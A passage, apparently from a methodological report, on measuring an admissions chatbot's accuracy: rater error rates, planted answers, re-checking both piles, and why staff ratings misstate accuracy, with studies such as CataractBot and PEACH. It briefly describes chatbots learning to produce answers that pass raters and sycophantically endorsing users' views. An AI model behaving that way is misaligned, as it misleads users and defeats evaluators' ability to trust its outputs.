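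These rates can't be applied to an admissions chatbot. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so the freelancers had to decide without reading most of the passage. An admission officer can look up a closing date in under a minute. The wrong option was always the one that had fooled the most people earlier. The models were small even for 2024, and they always argued for their choices. The researchers also chose most of the sample so that right and wrong answers were equally common. In a log where 92% of answers are right, raters may become less suspicious and miss more of the errors.

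The mechanism could still affect a university that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up clicks or its own raters' verdicts. The chatbot may learn to produce answers that pass, which would raise both *f* and the reported accuracy.

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues used a more familiar task. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately. If 13 to 15 is the count for each faulty draft, *f* was between 65% and 75%. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. But these physicians were trying to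 get through their messages, and a rater whose only job is to find mistakes should do better.

Experts who are explicitly checking an AI's work also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong ratings among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

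Raters with these error rates would make a good chatbot look worse than it is. If its true accuracy were 92%, they would report 87%, because they would mark 10% of the correct answers wrong (9.2% of all answers) and miss 56% of the wrong ones (about 4.5% of all answers). Only about 28% of the answers they marked wrong would really be wrong. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the raters are catching the errors.

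### Why wrong answers pass

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated four chatbots' answers over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. Two analysts then compared the evaluations with their own. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. They also seemed to look for the right keywords, such as the name of a country or institution, and assume that an answer containing them was on the right track.

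In the last round, some questions were about things that didn't exist. One was about what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, drawing on other documents. None of the evaluators reported this, although the form included a question specifically about errors.

This study is small and relies on its analysts' interpretation instead of a measured error rate. But it also includes an example of the opposite mistake, where an evaluator criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief. If raters treat length as a sign of quality, they will pass long wrong answers and reject short correct ones, so both *f* and *r* will rise.

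Raters also miss errors when they don't open the source. "Applications close on 31 July" looks as plausible as "Applications close on 20 July", and a rater can't tell which is right without looking it up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts against companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of look-ups, and the reviewer was an LLM, but a human who never opens the source has no better way to spot a wrong number. People may also check less when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

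Raters who see the chatbot's answer before forming their own may be swayed by it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Raters checking a log of mostly correct answers could come to trust a chatbot in the same way.

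A simple remedy is to have the rater write a short answer to the question, such as a date or a total, before seeing the chatbot's reply. This takes longer, and it doesn't work for open questions such as which major would suit an introvert. But it works well for deadlines and score calculations, where an unnoticed mistake can cause an applicant to lose a place.

Tired raters probably miss more errors. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on superficial features as the tasks became denser. But the questions and forms changed from round to round, so either fatigue or harder material could explain this. A university can test for fatigue by comparing how many known wrong answers its raters pass early and late in a session. With 30 known wrong answers in each half, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance. Until it has tested this, it makes sense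 to keep sessions short and put the answers in random order, so that one type of question doesn't always come last.

### Expertise, practice and help from AI

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared two levels of expertise by having experts judge long, AI-written reports on computer science questions. The experts were "near-experts" on questions close to their own field that they picked from an existing list, and "deep experts" on questions they wrote themselves about topics they knew intimately.

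Raters with deeper knowledge did not always agree more with an LLM judge. Agreement about which report had more relevant paragraphs rose from 43% to 55%, but agreement about how well citations supported the reports' claims fell from 63% to 53%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deep experts have more specific expectations about the evidence a claim needs.

The researchers then showed the experts the judge's reasons in cases where the judge and the expert had disagreed about relevance. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts more often treated the difference as a matter of opinion. For an admissions chatbot, this suggests giving difficult questions about priority points to the officer who handles them every day, because a colleague with general knowledge may be easier to talk out of a correct objection.

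The study had only five experts, who judged different questions in the two conditions, and it had no independent record of the truth, so we can't tell from it whether the deep experts were right more often. When two experts compared the same pair of reports, they agreed on which was better, or that the two were tied, only 55% of the time. Asking whether a deadline is correct should produce much less disagreement than asking which report is better.

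Practice also seems to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, using web searches. The workers matched the verdicts of specially trained raters 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, after people in the pool had practised, though some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out. In the first round, taking a majority vote instead of a single verdict raised accuracy to 80.6%, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of the raters make.

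Jain and colleagues also gave some workers help from an AI fact-checker. The most useful version showed only search results and relevant quotations. On the sentences that were hardest for the AI, it raised workers' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict with its reasoning helped more when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest version, which showed reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy overall.

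A university could therefore have software find the relevant official passage for each answer, but should hide any automatic verdict until the rater has decided. The university should also test whether experienced raters still benefit from the passages.

### When builders mark their own system

As far as the paper shows, the people who built MARAUS also rated its answers. Even honest builders may miss errors an outsider would catch, because they know what the chatbot was supposed to do and can read a vague sentence as the correct statement they intended. They may also have chosen its documents. If they wrongly believe last year's bonus table is still in force, they will load it into the chatbot and then mark the answers against it.

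Repairs make this worse, because builders can fix only the errors they notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the builders recognise 60 of them and never reject a correct answer. They then fix the causes of 50 of those 60. On the same questions, their measured accuracy rises from 94% to 99%, while the true accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. They have removed half of the errors but think they have removed five sixths. They miss 40 of the 50 wrong answers that remain, so their false acceptance rate has doubled from 40% to 80%. Correcting with the old rate gives 98%, which is still too high. The university should measure *f* again after every major round of repairs.

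Wen and colleagues make a related point about developers who look at a few examples to see whether a model has improved. Like other human raters, these developers can be persuaded by a model that has become more convincing.

Builders can see things that outsiders can't, such as which passages the search retrieved and which route a question took through the software. They may also know that the chatbot struggles when an applicant mentions two priority groups, or that a fee table was split in the wrong place. This knowledge makes them useful in the check. They can suggest which questions need extra attention and explain the errors afterwards, while an admission officer who didn't work on the chatbot gives the final verdict. If no outsider has time to read the whole sample, one can mark part of it independently, which at least shows whether the builders are more lenient.

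### Planting answers

The most direct way to measure *f* and *r* is to mix answers with known verdicts into the raters' normal work. The university takes real questions from the log and has an expert prepare some wrong replies and confirm some correct ones. The wrong replies should look like the chatbot's usual writing and contain the kinds of mistakes it really makes, such as an old deadline, a bonus added twice or an invented requirement. Raters should know that the batch contains planted answers but not which ones, and those answers should not count towards the chatbot's accuracy.

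Some of the planted answers should be wrong because of what they leave out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. If every planted error were a false statement, *f* would tend to look too low.

Choosing which errors to plant is the weak point of this method. The *EduPanel* experts caught almost twice as many of the largest errors as of the smallest, so a university could get a flattering result by planting obvious mistakes or an alarming one by planting subtle ones. Copying wrong answers from earlier logs makes the set more realistic, but it includes only errors that somebody has already caught. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because if half of a batch is wrong, raters will soon notice and read more suspiciously than usual.

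### Re-checking both piles

Alternatively, an expert can re-check some of the raters' verdicts, with access to all the sources and no time limit. The expert has to look at answers the raters passed as well as those they rejected.

Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers, passing 920 and rejecting 80. The expert re-checks all 80 rejected answers and finds 62 wrong and 18 correct. The expert also re-checks a random 200 of the 920 passed answers and finds 9 errors, or 4.5%, which suggests about 41 errors among all 920. In total, about 103 answers are wrong, so the true accuracy is about 90%. The raters missed about 41 of the 103 errors, so *f* is 40%, and rejected 18 of the 897 correct answers, so *r* is 2%.

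If the expert had re-checked only the 80 rejected answers, that would have removed the 18 false alarms but left the 41 misses. The reported accuracy would have risen from 92% to 93.8%, further from the true figure, even though all the expert's decisions were right. The re-checks of flagged issues in the EBU and BBC study had the same limitation.

Checking only the mistakes a rater flags doesn't show how many the rater missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 scientific papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers inserted 90 of their own, and it found only 60% of those.

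Re-checking both piles measures the chatbot's real errors, so nobody has to guess which mistakes to plant. But finding a few misses takes many re-checks. With 9 errors in 200 passed answers, the share of errors among all passed answers could be from 2.4% to 8.3%, which puts the true accuracy of the 1,000 answers between 86% and 92%. At five minutes per answer, the 280 re-checks would take about 23 hours.

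If the university can get only a few hours of the expert's time, the expert should re-check a random sample of each pile instead of finishing the rejected pile first. The expert should also look up the current rules independently, because reusing the raters' documents would repeat any mistakes in them.

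## Whether staff ratings can stand in for accuracy

An expert needs about three working days to re-check 280 answers. Asking staff to rate the chatbot takes a few minutes, and MARAUS already has such a rating, 4.5 out of 5. It would be convenient if a rating like this could replace a hand check.

### Verdicts, ratings and satisfaction

A verdict is a judgement about one answer. A staff rating is an employee's score for the chatbot as a whole, and user satisfaction is how happy the people asking the questions are with it. Suppose an applicant asks for the closing date and quickly gets a polite reply with last year's date. A rater who looks up the date will mark the answer wrong, but the applicant may be delighted, and an admissions officer who took few phone calls that week may give the chatbot 5 out of 5.

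The Canada Revenue Agency's telephone staff scored 92% for accuracy, and its reviewers rated their service as professional and efficient 96% of the time. If both figures are shares of the same calls, at least 4% of calls were professional and efficient but inaccurate.

Nguyen-Duc and colleagues call MARAUS's score of 4.5 "perceived user satisfaction", but they define it as a rating by university staff. They report no score from the applicants who used the chatbot.

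### Why 4.5 out of 5 doesn't mean 90%

A staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 does not confirm the 92% accuracy, because no score corresponds to a known share of correct answers. Dividing 4.5 by 5 gives 90%, but on a scale from 1 to 5, the same method would give 20% to a chatbot that got everything wrong and received the lowest score from everyone. Counting from the bottom of the scale instead gives (4.5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 87.5%, and there is no reason to prefer either calculation.

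An average also doesn't show how the raters differed. Four 4s and four 5s average 4.5, but so do seven 5s and a 1, and the 1 could come from the only officer who checked the bonus calculations. Mixing officers with test users makes this worse, since test users may not know the admission rules. If four officers gave 4s and four test users gave 5s, the people best able to spot mistakes would have given the lower ratings. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

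The number of people who gave a rating is unclear. Seven whole-number scores can't average 4.5, because totals of 31 and 32 give 4.43 and 4.57. Either more than seven people took part, some gave half points, or the 4.5 is an average over several questions.

### Four assumptions behind a staff rating

Despite this arithmetic, there are reasons to trust staff ratings. Admission officers answer applicants' questions for a living, and applicants complain to them when something goes wrong. A high rating from officers would be good evidence of accuracy if they knew the right answers, saw enough of the chatbot's answers, rated correctness rather than convenience, and had no stake in the result.

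Officers can be wrong, even though they know more than most applicants. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada phoned the country's tax agency about benefits, 56% of the answers were accurate but only 33% were complete. Someone who forgets an exception on the phone is unlikely to notice when a chatbot leaves it out. In Hanoi, admission officers worked from a shared folder and old emails, and their replies were often inconsistent because they had different versions of the same documents. An officer with last year's bonus table would approve a chatbot answer based on that table.

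Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is right. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written research reports without help were right only 60.8% of the time, although they reported high confidence. They had to compare several long sources to check those claims, so officers should be much more accurate when checking a closing date.

Officers may also read too few of the chatbot's answers to judge its accuracy. Applicants put their questions to MARAUS directly, and Nguyen-Duc and colleagues don't report how many answers the officers read before rating the chatbot. An officer who tries 20 questions on a chatbot with 92% accuracy has a 19% chance of seeing no mistakes. The mistakes that officers hear about from applicants are also unrepresentative, because an applicant who gets a confusing answer will phone, but one who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to.

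The MARAUS officers' comments suggest that convenience mattered a great deal in their ratings. They reported far fewer repetitive questions, and they liked the citations and the replies tailored to an applicant's scores. These are real benefits, but a chatbot spares officers repetitive questions even when its answers are wrong, as long as applicants believe them. The citations have more to do with accuracy, because an officer can follow them to the source, although a reply can also cite last year's notice.

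Finally, people tend to favor a product when they are talking to its maker. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India. In one experiment, an interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and mentioned that one used her new video player. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the phone with her player as the other. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely. Rickshaw drivers preferred the interviewer's video even when the researchers had made it visibly worse.

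The difference in status was much larger there than between an admission officer and a colleague. Still, five of the MARAUS paper's six authors list the university as an affiliation, and its senior leadership supported the project, so an officer might hesitate to give the chatbot a 2.

Bias can also lower a rating. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians assess answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors', while another group who didn't know rated the two about equally. An officer who fears losing the job to a chatbot might be similarly harsh.

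All four assumptions are therefore doubtful for MARAUS. The 4.5 rating is some evidence of accuracy, because if the chatbot had been wrong half the time, the officers would probably have heard about it. But we can't use it to determine whether the true accuracy was 92% or 82%.

### Asking experts about every answer

An eye hospital in Bangalore used a much better design. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, describe a 24-week deployment of CataractBot, which answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp. It received 1,992 messages from 318 patients and people accompanying them. Five doctors and two patient coordinators checked the answers.

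CataractBot classified each question as medical or logistical, answered it from the hospital's documents within about ten seconds, and marked the reply as unverified. The patient's doctor received each medical question with the chatbot's answer and was asked, "Is the answer accurate and complete?" The doctor could click "Yes", "No" or "Send to Patient Coordinator". After a "Yes", the chatbot told the patient that an expert had verified the answer. After a "No", the doctor typed a correction, which the chatbot used to write a new answer. Coordinators did the same for logistical questions, such as those about schedules and insurance. If nobody responded within three hours, the request also went to a second expert.

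This avoids several problems with an overall rating. The experts rated specific answers for accuracy and completeness, and a careless "Yes" could harm their own patients. They clicked "Yes" for 84.5% of the medical answers they rated and 69.5% of the logistical ones. The overall share of "Yes" ratings rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four.

### What else the clicks recorded

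Even these percentages don't quite measure accuracy, because the experts used the buttons to get their work done. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to experts | 1,268 | 529 |
| "Yes" | 1,065 | 282 |
| "No" | 195 | 124 |
| Never rated | 8 | 123 |
| "Yes", of rated answers | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| "Yes", of all answers | 84.0% | 53.3% |

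About 145 of the 319 "No" clicks were for refusals. CataractBot had no access to patients' records, so "I don't know" was the right reply when someone asked what time their surgery was. The patient still needed the time, and an expert had to click "No" to supply it. Leaving refusals out raises the share of approved answers from 81% to 88% or 89%. When the researchers read the messages themselves, they found hallucinations in only five.

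The unrated answers matter more for the logistical figure. The true share of correct answers could be anywhere from 53% to 77%, depending on how many of those 123 were right. The experts didn't skip answers at random. Most of the skipped logistical questions came the day before surgery, when patients asked the same things repeatedly. Sachdeva and colleagues also found that experts often neglected questions about individual patients, because those corrections couldn't go into the chatbot's documents to save work later. CataractBot tended to do badly on such questions, so 69.5% is probably too high an estimate for all logistical answers.

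Some verdicts depended on which doctor gave them. CataractBot told a patient to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and one doctor approved this. Another doctor changed it to two weeks. The senior surgeon who maintained the chatbot's documents added the second version to them, and afterwards the chatbot recommended 10 days, two weeks, or 10 to 14 days. Doctors kept correcting it to the wait they preferred. Admission officers should have fewer disagreements like this, because a deadline has an official source.

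The "Send to Patient Coordinator" button was even more misleading. Experts used it to pass on 112 questions. If the chatbot had misclassified all of them, its error rate would be 6.2%, but the researchers checked 60 and found that it had classified every one correctly. Doctors had been using the button to delegate simple medical questions, such as what light meal to eat before surgery. By the rule of three, at most about 5% of the 112 questions, or about six, were real mistakes.

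The rise from 65.6% to 84.6% may also overstate the improvement in accuracy. "I don't know" replies became about 8 percentage points less common, which could account for up to 8 of the 19 points. That made the chatbot more useful without necessarily making its other answers more accurate. The hospital had also been adding the experts' corrections to the documents, so doctors were increasingly approving advice that they or their colleagues had written. This was a real improvement if the advice was good, but the doctors would probably have approved it even if it was wrong.

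They also worked fast. In *CataractBot* (2024), which covers an earlier pilot, a doctor estimated that each answer took 15 to 20 seconds. A doctor could recognise familiar advice in that time but could hardly look anything up.

### What satisfied users can tell us

Users are even less able than staff to judge accuracy, since most ask because they don't know the answer. In the CataractBot pilot, 77% of users surveyed found the replies useful, appropriate and informative, while experts approved 67% of the answers they received for checking. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts answers. The users had also received the experts' corrections, so their ratings partly reflected those corrections.

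GOV.UK Chat's user survey results stayed similar even as its accuracy improved considerably. In a survey of 157 users of the 2023 prototype, which wasn't accurate enough for GOV.UK, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later, more accurate app pilot, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, according to the Government Digital Service.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the app survey had only 45 responses, which gives the 64% a confidence interval of about 50% to 77%, and because users may have come to expect more of chatbots since 2023. A test of answer speed is more informative. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers, even though speed alone doesn't make an answer more accurate.

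Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users also believed the chatbot's answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, while others thought they would notice any mistakes. After the team redesigned the warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be wrong. Applicants might similarly trust a chatbot because it carries a university's logo.

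In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shekar and colleagues tested whether the public could tell good medical answers from bad ones. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and 96 online participants then rated a selection without knowing the grades. The participants gave the accurate answers an average of 4.26 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the low-accuracy ones 4.06. They judged 95% of the accurate answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. The low-accuracy group included answers that physicians considered doubtful rather than false, and GPT-3 is now very old. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can score above 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness with answers that doctors wouldn't endorse.

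People do better when they can test an answer. In Kabir and colleagues' *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers by people, and could search the web and run the code. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. They failed to spot 39% of the wrong answers. But on average they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, so their ratings reflected a large difference in quality even though they were unreliable for single answers. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and 52% of the 517 answers the researchers checked contained errors. Today's errors are rarer and probably harder to spot.

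Users can also dislike an answer because it is right. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 people in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical chatbot conversations. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended inappropriate treatments that are common in India, such as antibiotics for a cold. The second chatbot was preferred by 54 people, which is too close to an even split to establish a majority, but the correct advice had no clear advantage either. When the researchers added a short explanation of why the usual treatment was unsuitable, a new group's preferences shifted towards the chatbot that followed the guidelines. An applicant who learns that 24 points isn't enough may likewise give a correct answer a thumbs-down.

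People also like being agreed with, and they don't always notice when it happens. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had the LLM GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It endorsed the writer's view of events more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist. The 94 members of the public who rated a sample found the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even when asked to look for endorsement, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

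Endorsing a writer's view isn't a factual error, and sometimes the view is fair. The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. But the same weakness could matter in admissions. If an applicant writes, "So I don't need the certificate, right?", a chatbot that warmly but wrongly agrees may get a good rating, and the applicant may lose a place by following its advice.

### What ratings are good for

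An accurate chatbot can still provide bad service, and ratings are a good way to find this out. One CataractBot user said that eye drops were due every two hours, so an answer that took longer than that to verify was useless. Another asked whether surgery could wait until February, and the doctor replaced the chatbot's "I don't know" with "Please come and check". This may have been sound advice, but the patient had already had a full examination, and another visit would have taken two or three hours. Someone checking only for correctness could easily have passed both replies.

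Staff are the best source on workload. If officers report that they no longer answer the tuition question hundreds of times a day, that is a good reason to keep the chatbot, as long as somebody else checks what it tells applicants about tuition. Staff can also notice when replies are rude, too long or hard to follow on a phone.

Officers' complaints also help raters find errors. If they report 40 suspicious answers, raters can read all 40 as a separate group in a stratified sample.

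### When a staff rating is evidence of accuracy

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy separately from staff ratings. It tested a chatbot that advises staff at a Singapore hospital on preparing patients for surgery. Nurses and junior doctors made their own decisions, consulting a senior doctor if necessary, before asking the chatbot. Anaesthesiologists graded its answers against the hospital's guidelines, or against international guidelines and expert consensus where the hospital had none, and found 78 of 80 accurate. Two junior doctors rated qualities such as clarity and perceived safety, and the average ratings ranged from 4.3 to 4.75 out of 5.

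Having staff decide before seeing the chatbot's answer protects them from being swayed by it, but their decision shouldn't automatically be treated as correct. PEACH's first answers matched the senior doctor's recommendation in 53 of 58 cases. The graders found only two wrong answers among all 80, so they must have accepted the chatbot's answer in at least three of the five cases where it differed from the doctor's.

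A university could treat its officers' ratings as evidence of accuracy under these conditions:

- Officers rate individual answers from a random sample, and the university reports how many they left unrated.
- The question is whether the answer is accurate and complete, with separate buttons for refusals, for passing a question on, and for correct answers that the officer would have worded differently.
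- Officers work out or look up the answer in the current rules before they see the chatbot's reply.
- They didn't build the chatbot, and neither its builders nor their managers can see who gave which rating.
- A second officer rates some of the same answers, and the university measures how many known errors the officers miss.

Ratings collected this way amount to a hand check and take about as long. An overall score such as 4.5 can't meet these conditions, but a university could test whether it rises and falls with accuracy. Someone would first have to measure the accuracy of two versions of the chatbot by hand, choosing versions similar in tone and speed but with different accuracy, say 92% and 80%. Officers would then try both without knowing these figures. If they rated the versions 4.5 and 3.6, a later fall in their ratings would be a reason to look for errors. If they rated them 4.5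 and 4.4, the university would learn very little about accuracy from their ratings.
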